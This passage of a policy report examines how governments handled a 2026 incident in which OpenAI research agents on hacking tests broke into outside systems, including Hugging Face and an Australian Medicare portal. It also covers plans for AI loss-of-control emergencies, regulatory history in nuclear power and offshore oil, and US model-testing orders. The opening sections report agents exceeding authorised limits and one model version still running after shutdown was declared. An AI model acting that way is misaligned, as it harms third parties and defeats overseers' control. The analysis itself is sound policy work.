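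| Coordinate | Unified Coordination Group | The two companies, directly |

In its account of the initial response, OpenAI names its lawyers, CrowdStrike, the two research organisations and the affected companies, but no government agency. Officials may still have been involved. It is also doubtful that the attack was "significant" in the directive's sense, because the harm was mostly to two companies, although OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. A threshold based on harm would bring the government in late for an incident that matters because of the capability it reveals.

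### When the attacker is a company's product

After an ordinary hack, the FBI usually has to find a person or a foreign state, which can take months. This incident was easier in one way because OpenAI, the attacker's owner, could find the attacker in its own logs and switch it off. But even OpenAI did not know everywhere it was running. Its staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

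OpenAI was also a victim, because the agents had compromised its research systems. Under the directive, CISA would have helped OpenAI while the FBI investigated it. Keeping these agencies separate is useful because a company will tell more to officials who are there to help it than to those who might build a case against it. That benefit disappears if CISA passes everything to the FBI, but the FBI may miss the most important evidence if CISA shares nothing. The law would have to specify what CISA may share and what a prosecutor may do with it.

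OpenAI holds most of the evidence. By October it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reports. Few police forces could run a search that large, but an investigator could choose the searches and have the company run them while officials watch. Some independent checking would still be necessary, because OpenAI uses its own AI models to help with the search, and these may have the same blind spots as the models they are checking.

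The government also can't start its part until it knows about the incident. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind, although California does require reports of certain critical ones. If OpenAI had reported the compromised server to CISA on 5 July and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion into its systems as soon as it found it, an analyst with both reports might have seen the connection before 20 July. This seems to be a strong argument for a single place to report, even if several agencies then share the work.

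### Repair, compensation and permission to restart

The owners of the affected systems did the repairs after both break-ins, and no institution held the whole rebuilding role in either case. OpenAI rebuilt the parts of its research network that the agents had compromised. The Australian government closed the Medicare portal and moved the data to more secure systems, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). This arrangement works when the victim is competent and the damage is small. In 2024, Australia's national auditor found that Services Australia was not well placed "to ensure business continuity or disaster recovery" after a major breach, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). If the agent had wiped the payment records instead of reading statistics, Services Australia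 would probably have needed outside help.

Compensation would be a matter for negotiation or the courts. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for Australia's official review mentions liabilities only in a question about whether the law does enough to deter such incidents. A large company can afford to sue OpenAI or settle privately, but a small clinic that loses a week's appointments cannot wait three years for a judgment. It would need a fund that pays first and recovers the money from the AI company later.

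OpenAI itself decided when to resume. After the alert of 5 July, the company spent two days fixing the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet on 8 July. Whoever approved the restart did not know how the agents were working together, which mattered more than the faults that had been fixed. After 20 July OpenAI was stricter, restarting models one type of work at a time, with limits on their network access and closer monitoring.

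In Salisbury, the environment department judged whether a site was clean, and the council decided when to reopen it. Responsibility for AI tests could be divided similarly, with an outside evaluator judging whether the company had understood and fixed the failure before the company chose when to restart. On 7 July, someone with no stake in the test results might have asked why a second alert came so soon after the first.

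A good objection to requiring outside approval is that OpenAI runs these tests to learn how dangerous a model is before release, so every week of delay also postpones the discovery of new dangers. The evaluator would need a deadline of days and staff who could meet it. Requiring approval after every fault in a laboratory would also be excessive, so the requirement could apply only when agents have entered somebody else's systems or taken control of the company's own.

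### What governments did

US officials responded mostly by asking questions. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, according to Fortune. In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach the same month, Axios reported. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The investigation could lead to penalties, but the FTC has no role in an emergency.

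Australia moved faster once its leaders knew of the breach. On the day Albanese announced it, his department published the terms of a rapid review. The department worked with the cyber coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The review covered reporting duties, the roles of government bodies, companies' obligations and whether criminal law was adequate. These were the right subjects, though Services Australia was helping to review its own performance.

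ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that ministers had said the review would consider whether to refer the matter to the police. The Australian Federal Police later told parliament that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Neither ministers nor the police took responsibility for deciding whether to investigate. OpenAI may have committed no offence, since the criminal law generally requires that a person meant to break in, but the police are better placed than ministers to decide whether to look into it.

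On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Albanese said that companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (actions by an AI model that its makers did not intend). CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he also announced a regulator that would test models independently and impose "significant penalties". The recommendations are weaker than his speech. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the one on reporting, under which the government need only "consider" a mandatory scheme with deadlines. Under another, it would consider an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

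One of the less prominent recommendations, which may be the most useful, is that the government explore ways to protect companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. The protection would be modelled on existing limits on how agencies may use what they learn from victims of cyberattacks. It would reduce companies' fear that what they tell the people helping them will be used to prosecute them. It should cover the report but not the conduct, because otherwise a company could excuse a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

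The review also led the government to promise clearer rules on when its own agencies must report and escalate incidents. It is hard to tell whether those rules will prevent another nine-day delay, because the government has published the review's recommendations without its findings. The new regulator would not solve that problem because it would supervise companies, and the government would still need an agency to lead the response when an attack begins.

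### Plans for an AI emergency

Researchers had proposed plans for such emergencies before 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) drew on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. It examined whether the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: a powerful AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its approach requires the government to follow AI progress closely and write response plans in advance.

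*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, concentrates on the first of these threats. It divides the work into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, and gives tasks to both developers and governments. Developers are likely to see the first signs, so the plan depends on clear rules about when they must alert the government, and on officials who know how to respond.

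In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House assigned tasks to specific agencies. CAISI would work with industry to include AI in the standards and methods of incident response teams. CISA would revise its instructions for handling incidents, and the Department of Homeland Security would lead a new centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. Adding AI to the existing cyber arrangements is cheaper than building a new response body. However, it keeps the assumption that the company whose systems are at risk is the victim, although in July that company also owned the AI agent that attacked.

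The 2026 incidents are better evidence about escalation than about the other stages. In both cases, someone had the facts but either missed their importance or told the wrong person. A plan could fix much of this cheaply by listing the signs that require staff to stop a test and providing a phone number that someone answers at night.

Critics can fairly object that such a plan would produce too many alarms. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If senior officials had to meet over every report, they would soon send their deputies instead. A duty officer could take all the reports and call a meeting only if the agents were still running, had entered a government or hospital system, or had copied themselves somewhere the company could not reach.

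Another objection is that planners may prepare for the wrong emergency. A plan for an AI system that resists human control might have gone unused in July, because the agents were trying to pass a test and OpenAI could still switch them off. Officials who expect a dramatic emergency may not recognise that one has begun when the first sign is a message in a tip-off inbox. Planners can avoid this by basing plans on what responders must do, such as finding every running copy of a model, whatever the agents' reasons. The version that OpenAI found on 29 July suggests that this step alone needs practice.

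Shutting down a model also becomes much harder after release. The research model had no customers, so OpenAI could stop it with little disruption to anyone else. If hospitals and banks depended on a faulty model, switching it off could do more harm in the first hour than leaving it on. OpenAI would not know which wards would lose a service, and the health authorities would not know how to switch the model off, so the two would have to agree beforehand on who gives the order and what the hospitals would use instead. RAND's stages end with containment and mitigation, so a government that followed them would still have to decide who tells the hospitals they can reconnect and who tells the company it can start again.

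## Promoting and policing an industry: nuclear power and offshore oil

An official who decides whether a company may restart a dangerous system can also be under orders to help the industry grow. The United States once gave one institution both tasks in nuclear power, and later did the same in offshore oil. It split both institutions after losing trust in their safety work. Japan separated the two tasks in nuclear power after the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011. Since 2024, American politicians have partly reversed the separation by telling the nuclear regulator not to delay the industry unnecessarily and by putting offshore leasing and safety back in one bureau.

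### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the atomic bomb programme from the army. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and gave the AEC two more tasks, encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards. Some commissioners feared that strict rules would hinder the new industry. One of them, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that its benefits might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

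The AEC had to choose between the two tasks in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor in Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own advisory committee of reactor experts said there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The commissioners at first kept the committee's report from the public and granted a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the companies could answer the open questions before applying to operate the reactor. Labour unions sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. By then Congress had made the advisory committee permanent and required it to publish its reports, so the commissioners could no longer overrule it in private.

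In 1961 the AEC separated its regulators from its promoters internally, with a director of regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. But reactor safety research stayed with the division that developed reactors, whose priority was a new type called the breeder, so the regulators depended on the promoters for their evidence.

This became a public problem in the early 1970s. If a main pipe burst in a large reactor, an emergency system had to flood the core before the fuel overheated. In tests on a small model in Idaho, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail, but the AEC's evidence that they would work was not much stronger. In January 1972 it began a hearing on its standards that lasted well over a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics based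 in Massachusetts, cross-examined the AEC's witnesses, and several of the AEC's own researchers testified that they doubted the official calculations. The final rules lowered the highest permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The change was modest, but the dispute seriously damaged the AEC's reputation.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated civilian reactors, and a new energy research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over development and weapons. Safety was one motive, but after the oil embargo of 1973 the government also wanted an agency that would find new sources of energy.

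The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, and the law gave it a research office, so it could commission its own tests. But it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licences. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. Engineers at the firm that designed the reactor wrote internal warnings, but nobody passed them to the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there too, the operators made much the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

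The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected safety as a whole. It also found traces of the AEC's old promotional attitude. Four years after the split, the regulators were no longer supposed to promote reactors, but most were the same people doing the same work, and they still had no reliable way to learn from near misses.

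### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check NISA's work.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the power for its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who in July 2012 called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The commission found that NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had both known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power, but the company did not act on the risk and NISA did not require it to.

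The second reviewer, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had done no better. In the 1990s it considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, decided that they need not, and then asked the power companies to write the justification. Its review therefore missed the same risks the companies had missed. Kurokawa's commission also blamed a lack of expertise. NISA's officials often knew less about reactors than the companies did, and moving the agency out of the ministry would not have fixed that.

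The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both bodies in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, and the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. The law barred its staff, in principle, from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, so they would have less reason to please a future employer. Most of its first staff still came from NISA.

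The authority issued new standards in 2013, and every reactor had to meet them before it could run again. The first restarted in August 2015, and by the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident had restarted. The authority was responsible for only part of the delay. Companies scrapped 21 reactors, courts halted others, and a restart in practice needs the local governor's agreement. In November 2024 the authority rejected Tsuruga 2, on the west coast, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. This was its first rejection under the new standards, and given NISA's record, a refusal like that is hard to imagine before 2011. The number of restarts shows how strict the authority has been, but nobody can yet say how much safer the restarted plants are. In the meantime Japan burned more imported gas and coal, which harmed people's health.

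A new regulator can also lose part of its mandate. In 2023 Japan's parliament gave the economy ministry the power to decide how long reactors may operate, and allowed them to run for more than 60 years by not counting time spent shut down. The Nuclear Regulation Authority still inspects ageing reactors. Its commissioners approved their part of the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that it did nothing to improve safety.

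### Promotion returns to the American nuclear regulator

A safety agency can regain a role in promoting its industry without any merger. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include a commitment to efficient licensing that would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The act also reduced the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for the NRC's time.

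President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order on reforming the NRC. The order gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. He also ordered the NRC to revise its rules wholesale, cut its staff, and reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. His stated aim is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

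Supporters of these changes argue that a regulator with no stake in a technology's benefits will consider only its dangers. If a reactor opens five years late, a coal plant may run for five more years, and nuclear inspectors do not have to consider the people its smoke will kill. Supporters also point to the cost of approval. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for the NRC's approval. Trump's order notes that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation.

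The comparison with 1978 is weaker than it seems. Power companies stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s partly because demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive. The two new reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were licensed in 2012, about four years after the application. The second opened in 2024, seven years late, and the project cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. Most of that delay came after licensing, when the builders had trouble with the design and parts and the main contractor went bankrupt. NuScale got its approval, but its first project was cancelled in 2023 because too few towns agreed to buy the electricity at the price offered.

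Critics worry most about the deadline. Under the multitask model, it will draw effort away from careful review, because it is easier to measure whether a decision came within 18 months than whether the review was careful. A reviewer who finds a doubtful weld in month 17 will have to choose between investigating it fully and meeting the deadline. The ADVANCE Act seems less worrying than the order. A duty to avoid unnecessary limits still leaves the NRC to decide which limits are necessary, and a regulator ought to explain why a slow review makes anyone safer. A fixed deadline, a national target for new reactors and a smaller staff together put pressure on the same reviewers, and the dismissal of a commissioner gives the other commissioners a reason not to resist it.

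### Offshore oil in one bureau

American offshore oil went through a split before anyone complained of a merger.

| Period | Who did what | Why the government changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1982 | The Geological Survey oversaw leases and collected revenue; the Bureau of Land Management sold the leases | Duplication, disputes over jurisdiction and lost revenue |
| 1982–2010 | The Minerals Management Service (MMS) did all of this offshore | The Deepwater Horizon disaster |
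| 2011–2026 | Separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue | Duplicate management and slow permits, according to the Interior Department |
| From July 2026 | One bureau handles leasing and safety; revenue stays separate | |

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026). In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general had already found that MMS employees accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with people who worked for the companies.

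Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, said in May 2010 that the MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and would have to be divided. A separate revenue office opened that October. In October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over inspections and enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs* explains that the department could reorganise them without a new law because none of the three had a statute of its own. A later secretary could therefore undo the split without a new law too.

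### Carrigan's evidence

Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, challenges the view that conflicting missions explain the failures behind the oil spill, Fukushima and the 2008 financial crisis. The book grew out of his 2012 Harvard doctoral thesis of the same name, in which he first tested whether regulators with other tasks generally do worse.

Carrigan used scores from the White House budget office, which rated almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008 on whether it met its goals. He grouped 1,062 programmes into 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score out of 100, weighted by funding. He also used a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

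| Type of agency | Agencies | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other tasks | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The conventional view passes this test. The mixed agencies scored 9 points lower than all the others together, and if mixing made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The true gap could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 16 points. It stayed at 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and political leaning, and again when he compared agencies within the same department. The mixed agencies scored 24% lower than the pure regulators. (The Cato Institute's review of the book gives 32%, which is how much higher the pure regulators scored.)

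Other results fit the conventional view less well. If mixed agencies sacrificed safety to their other work, their regulatory programmes should have scored lower than their other programmes. The averages were 49.0 for regulatory programmes and 48.2 for the others, so the two kinds of work suffered about equally. These averages could still hide some agencies that neglected regulation and others that neglected their other work. Mixing, funding and politics together explained only 11% of the variation between agencies.

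The scores have weaknesses. The Bush administration was rating its own programmes, and agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher. A difference in leaning about as large as that between the Labor Department and the Interior Department was worth 11 points. Only 11 agencies were purely regulatory. The budget office also rated whether programmes met their stated goals, which is not the same as preventing disasters. And Congress may give several tasks to agencies whose work is already hard, in which case separating the tasks would not raise the score by 9 points.

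Critics had accused the MMS of going easy on drillers because it collected money from them. Carrigan found that the agency's revenue and offshore staff were almost too separate for that to happen. In 2008, 56% of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana, while 69% of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado. The offshore staff did not even pass on all the production data that the auditors in Colorado needed. Until 2010, Congress complained about the revenue work and mostly praised the offshore work, the reverse of what one would expect if the agency had neglected safety to collect more money.

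Critics had also objected that Congress let the MMS keep some of the rent on offshore leases, which seemed to tie its budget to drilling. But companies pay that rent only until a lease starts producing, so an agency that wanted the money would have delayed drilling. Congress also fixed in advance how much rent the MMS could keep.

The same offices did handle both leasing and safety, and Carrigan accepts that this created the conditions for a conflict. But he thinks safety lost out to leasing mainly because of politics. In 1995 Congress waived some royalties to encourage drilling in deep water before the technology existed to do it safely. In 2006 it ordered the MMS to offer more than 8 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. From the mid-1990s it held no hearings on the agency's regulatory work. Opinion polls moved in the same direction. Carrigan argues that a pure safety regulator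 would have faced the same pressure, and that politicians would have called it a rogue agency if it had resisted.

This explains why safety lost out, but the structure may still have done harm. The head of a separate safety bureau can tell Congress in public that she has too few inspectors, whereas the director of the MMS had to weigh that complaint against the lease sales Congress had ordered. Carrigan himself concedes that separation might help to the extent that it protects officials from political pressure. He also notes that spills were at historically low levels until 2010, but a run of good years is weak evidence that anyone was managing the danger well when it consists of one huge accident in several decades.

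### Ten years of repairs

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, first reviewed the new bureaus in *Oil and Gas Management* (2012). The report found their work so interconnected that they had to write memoranda and standard procedures to coordinate it. BOEM reviewed a company's plans to explore and produce oil, and BSEE reviewed its drilling permits and inspected the rigs. The department's database lacked correction dates for about half of the violations that inspectors had found in the Gulf since 2000, so nobody could be sure that companies had fixed them. Most of those records came from the MMS, and the split did not repair them. The department also had trouble hiring, training and keeping staff.

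Some of this improved quickly. By 2014 there were 37 more inspectors than before the disaster. A new system listed about 104,000 violations, and 99% of them had a date showing when the company had corrected the problem or the bureau had withdrawn the charge.

Other problems were slower to change. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that BSEE was still investigating accidents under procedures from before 2010. In 2011 BSEE had made its environmental staff answer to headquarters so that regional managers could not overrule them to favour drilling. In 2015 it put them back under the regional directors without analysing the risk. A conflict that the government had removed by separating the bureaus could thus reappear inside one of them.

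A year later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) reported that BSEE had spent four years on a plan to inspect the riskiest platforms more closely, then halted it during the pilot. Headquarters had not listened enough to regional staff who had tried such inspections before. BSEE had also tried three times to develop measures of its own performance and still had none in use. It is hard to blame either the merger or the split for these management failures.

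The auditors also criticized the department for missing chances to have the bureaus' separate recruitment teams work together, Petroleum News reported. Another review, also covered by Petroleum News, supported keeping BSEE independent but said that it and BOEM needed a way to bring their disagreements to senior managers.

Energy Workforce's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021) reports that GAO took the restructuring of offshore oversight off its list of high-risk programmes in 2021. The auditors were therefore satisfied with the reorganisation about ten years after it happened, but not with all of the bureaus' work. Both bureaus were responsible for making sure that companies removed old wells and platforms, which can leak or break up if left in place. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* found that BSEE did not effectively enforce the deadlines for removal and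 that BOEM did not make sure companies could pay. According to gCaptain, more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for removal in June 2023, and BOEM held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds against removal costs of $40 billion to $70 billion. A company that cannot pay will not meet a deadline however firmly BSEE enforces it, so neither bureau could solve the problem alone.

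### Leasing and safety rejoin

In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would merge BOEM and BSEE, and on 10 July the Secretary of the Interior signed the order. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* makes the new bureau responsible for leasing, environmental review, inspections and enforcement. The revenue office stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The director has nine months to settle the final structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspections. Existing safety rules remain in force.

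The case for merging is partly practical. The two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, even though their regional offices were in the same cities. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, told AP that two overlapping agencies could understandably produce inconsistencies and delays. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, said that the government had split the MMS because its regulators were too cozy with industry, and that the merger would speed up risky projects. Two days before the secretary signed the order, senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Jared Huffman's office.

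The Department of the Interior also argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies, not the way the MMS was organised. The companies did cause the blowout, but the split was meant to address why the regulator had not made them work more safely. The presidential commission on the spill was among those who criticised the MMS's design.

The department's choice of what to merge looks odd given Carrigan's findings. It is joining leasing and safety, which he thought might conflict, while keeping revenue collection separate from safety, though he found little sign that the one had affected the other. But leasing and safety are also the two functions that most need to work together, since an engineer who knows the rock under a lease can help judge whether a well there is safe. Much will depend on whether the head of inspections can stop a project without the agreement of the person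 responsible for leasing. The order calls for "clear internal lines of authority" but leaves the director to draw them, and it cites the administration's "energy dominance" priorities as a reason for the merger.

### Expertise, money and data

Separating promotion from regulation solved a problem in each case. The NRC could pay for its own reactor tests, Japan's nuclear authority rejected a reactor, and for 15 years offshore oil rig inspectors reported to a director who wasn't responsible for selling leases. These are good reasons to keep the final decision on safety away from officials with growth targets, and they are relevant to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. But the offshore split also added a second set of managers and took years of reorganisation, during which the staff who should have been improving inspections were also rewriting procedures.

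But the expertise in drilling was still in the industry. Elizabeth Birnbaum, who led the MMS until May 2010, told the presidential commission that no school taught people to understand a drilling rig and that, like car mechanics, they had to learn through hands-on work. Inspectors in the MMS office at Lake Charles, Louisiana, had mostly worked for oil companies on the platforms they now inspected, according to an employee whom Carrigan quotes. Some had been friends with the companies' staff all their lives, and until 2007 employees there accepted hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from operators. A new bureau could ban the gifts, but it still had to recruit from the same towns. When a skill is new, a regulator may have nobody who has it. BSEE started work on cybersecurity in 2015 and again in 2020, with little result. It then hired a specialist to lead a third attempt, but GAO found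 that the bureau had paused the work until the specialist knew enough about the subject.

Budgets also depend on politicians, whichever agency receives them. Even the MMS's critics agreed that it had too few staff, and Congress could have paid for more inspectors without dividing the agency. Since 1990 the NRC has had to recover most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. This protects it from some cuts, but companies pay more when reviews take longer, and they complain to Congress about both the fees and the length of the reviews.

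The regulator's reliance on the company for data may be the hardest thing to change, because the company owns the reactor or the well and sees defects first. Some partial remedies don't depend on where the regulator sits. GAO reports that BSEE now requires companies to submit data on equipment failures and near misses, and can watch some wells in real time from a company's onshore offices. Neither helps much if the company falsifies what it submits. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric told the Japanese government that the company had hidden cracks. Officials gave TEPCO his name, and the public did not learn of the falsified records until 2002. A regulator outside the economy ministry might have protected him better, but it would still have relied on him to learn about the cracks.

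## Who tests frontier AI models in the United States

Federal testing of frontier AI models is voluntary, so officials have to ask companies for access, whereas American nuclear inspectors can require a company to open its plant and records. Joe Biden assigned the testing for each hazard to the agencies that knew most about it. In June 2026 Donald Trump replaced his plan with one that concentrates on hacking and gives the most important decision to the NSA. CAISI, the small civilian evaluator at the centre of Biden's plan, still tests models, but it lost two directors in 2026 and has stopped publishing its results.

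### Biden's division by hazard

The White House (2024) divided the testing of AI models among several agencies in a national security memorandum in October 2024. The AI Safety Institute, the part of the Commerce Department that later became CAISI, would lead unclassified tests before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act autonomously. The NSA would run classified tests of hacking, and the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would lead testing for nuclear and radiological risks. Classified tests for biological and chemical weapons needed more preparation, so the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute would first draw up a plan for them.

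The nuclear tests show why a government might divide the work this way. A tester can tell that a model has revealed a secret of bomb design only by knowing the secret. Very few people are allowed to know such secrets, so even a good biologist at the Commerce Department could not judge the model's answers.

Biden's plan also covered models that carry several hazards at once. Every agency that tested a model had to send its results to the institute within 30 days. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would tell the company and pass on recommendations. A company would therefore deal mainly with the institute, which would see the cyber and biological results together. The company would still decide whether to release the model, because the institute could only make recommendations.

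The shortest deadline for setting up the new tests was 120 days, which ran out in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. The Trump administration therefore had to decide whether to carry out the plan or drop it. Trump formally dropped it on 5 June 2026 by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a move from cautious governance to fast adoption.

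NSPM-11 mostly concerns AI that the military and intelligence agencies use. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. They may keep some of those methods secret.

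| Hazard | Testers under the 2024 memorandum | Testers named in the published orders of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Safety Institute (unclassified), NSA (classified) | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | None |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute (unclassified); classified tests still at the planning stage | None |
| Models acting autonomously | AI Safety Institute | None |

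The last column may overstate the change. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, which could name other testers, and agencies can keep testing under their ordinary powers, as CAISI does. But an agency that stopped testing for biological risks to save money would no longer violate any published instruction, and other agencies might not notice because the duty to share results has also been removed.

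### Executive Order 14409, role by role

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it is about defending computers. CISA must issue directives to civilian agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate their searches for software flaws and decide which to fix first. The Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

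Section 3, on model testing, calls for a classified benchmark, a standard process for scoring how well each model can hack, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design a voluntary scheme for companies | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and NIST on behalf of the Commerce Department |
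| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other War Department officials |
| Decide whether to release a model | The company | Nobody, unless it chooses to |

The order does not name CAISI. CAISI can contribute through its parent institute, NIST, but NIST only advises on the benchmark and is not on the list of officials the NSA director consults. Freeman and Rossi call this kind of advisory role mandatory consultation, which means the three agencies must consult NIST but may ignore its advice.

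The order also leaves it unclear which of the three builders leads. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the lead agency first for each task, with the NSA first for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the companies' scheme. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* names all three as leaders of the benchmark. In practice the NSA has taken a key role. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that by late August the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, though he did not say which companies were taking part.

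Even the NSA director's power is open to interpretation. The three agencies must "determine the threshold" for a covered model, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. On a strict reading, the director could have the power only to set the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien think the director decides which individual models are covered, and other readers think the director does both. An official who does both can move the threshold to include or exclude a particular model.

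For a company that takes part, the process has five steps:

1. The company asks whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model.
2. The agencies assess the model's hacking skill, and the NSA director decides.
3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
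4. The company and the government choose those partners together.
5. The company decides when to release the model more widely.

Every step is voluntary for the company, and under a separate clause nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer the agencies three days and still comply. Theo Bearman, a researcher whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, points out that outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. He also wants the scheme to specify what a company should do about the findings before it passes the model on.

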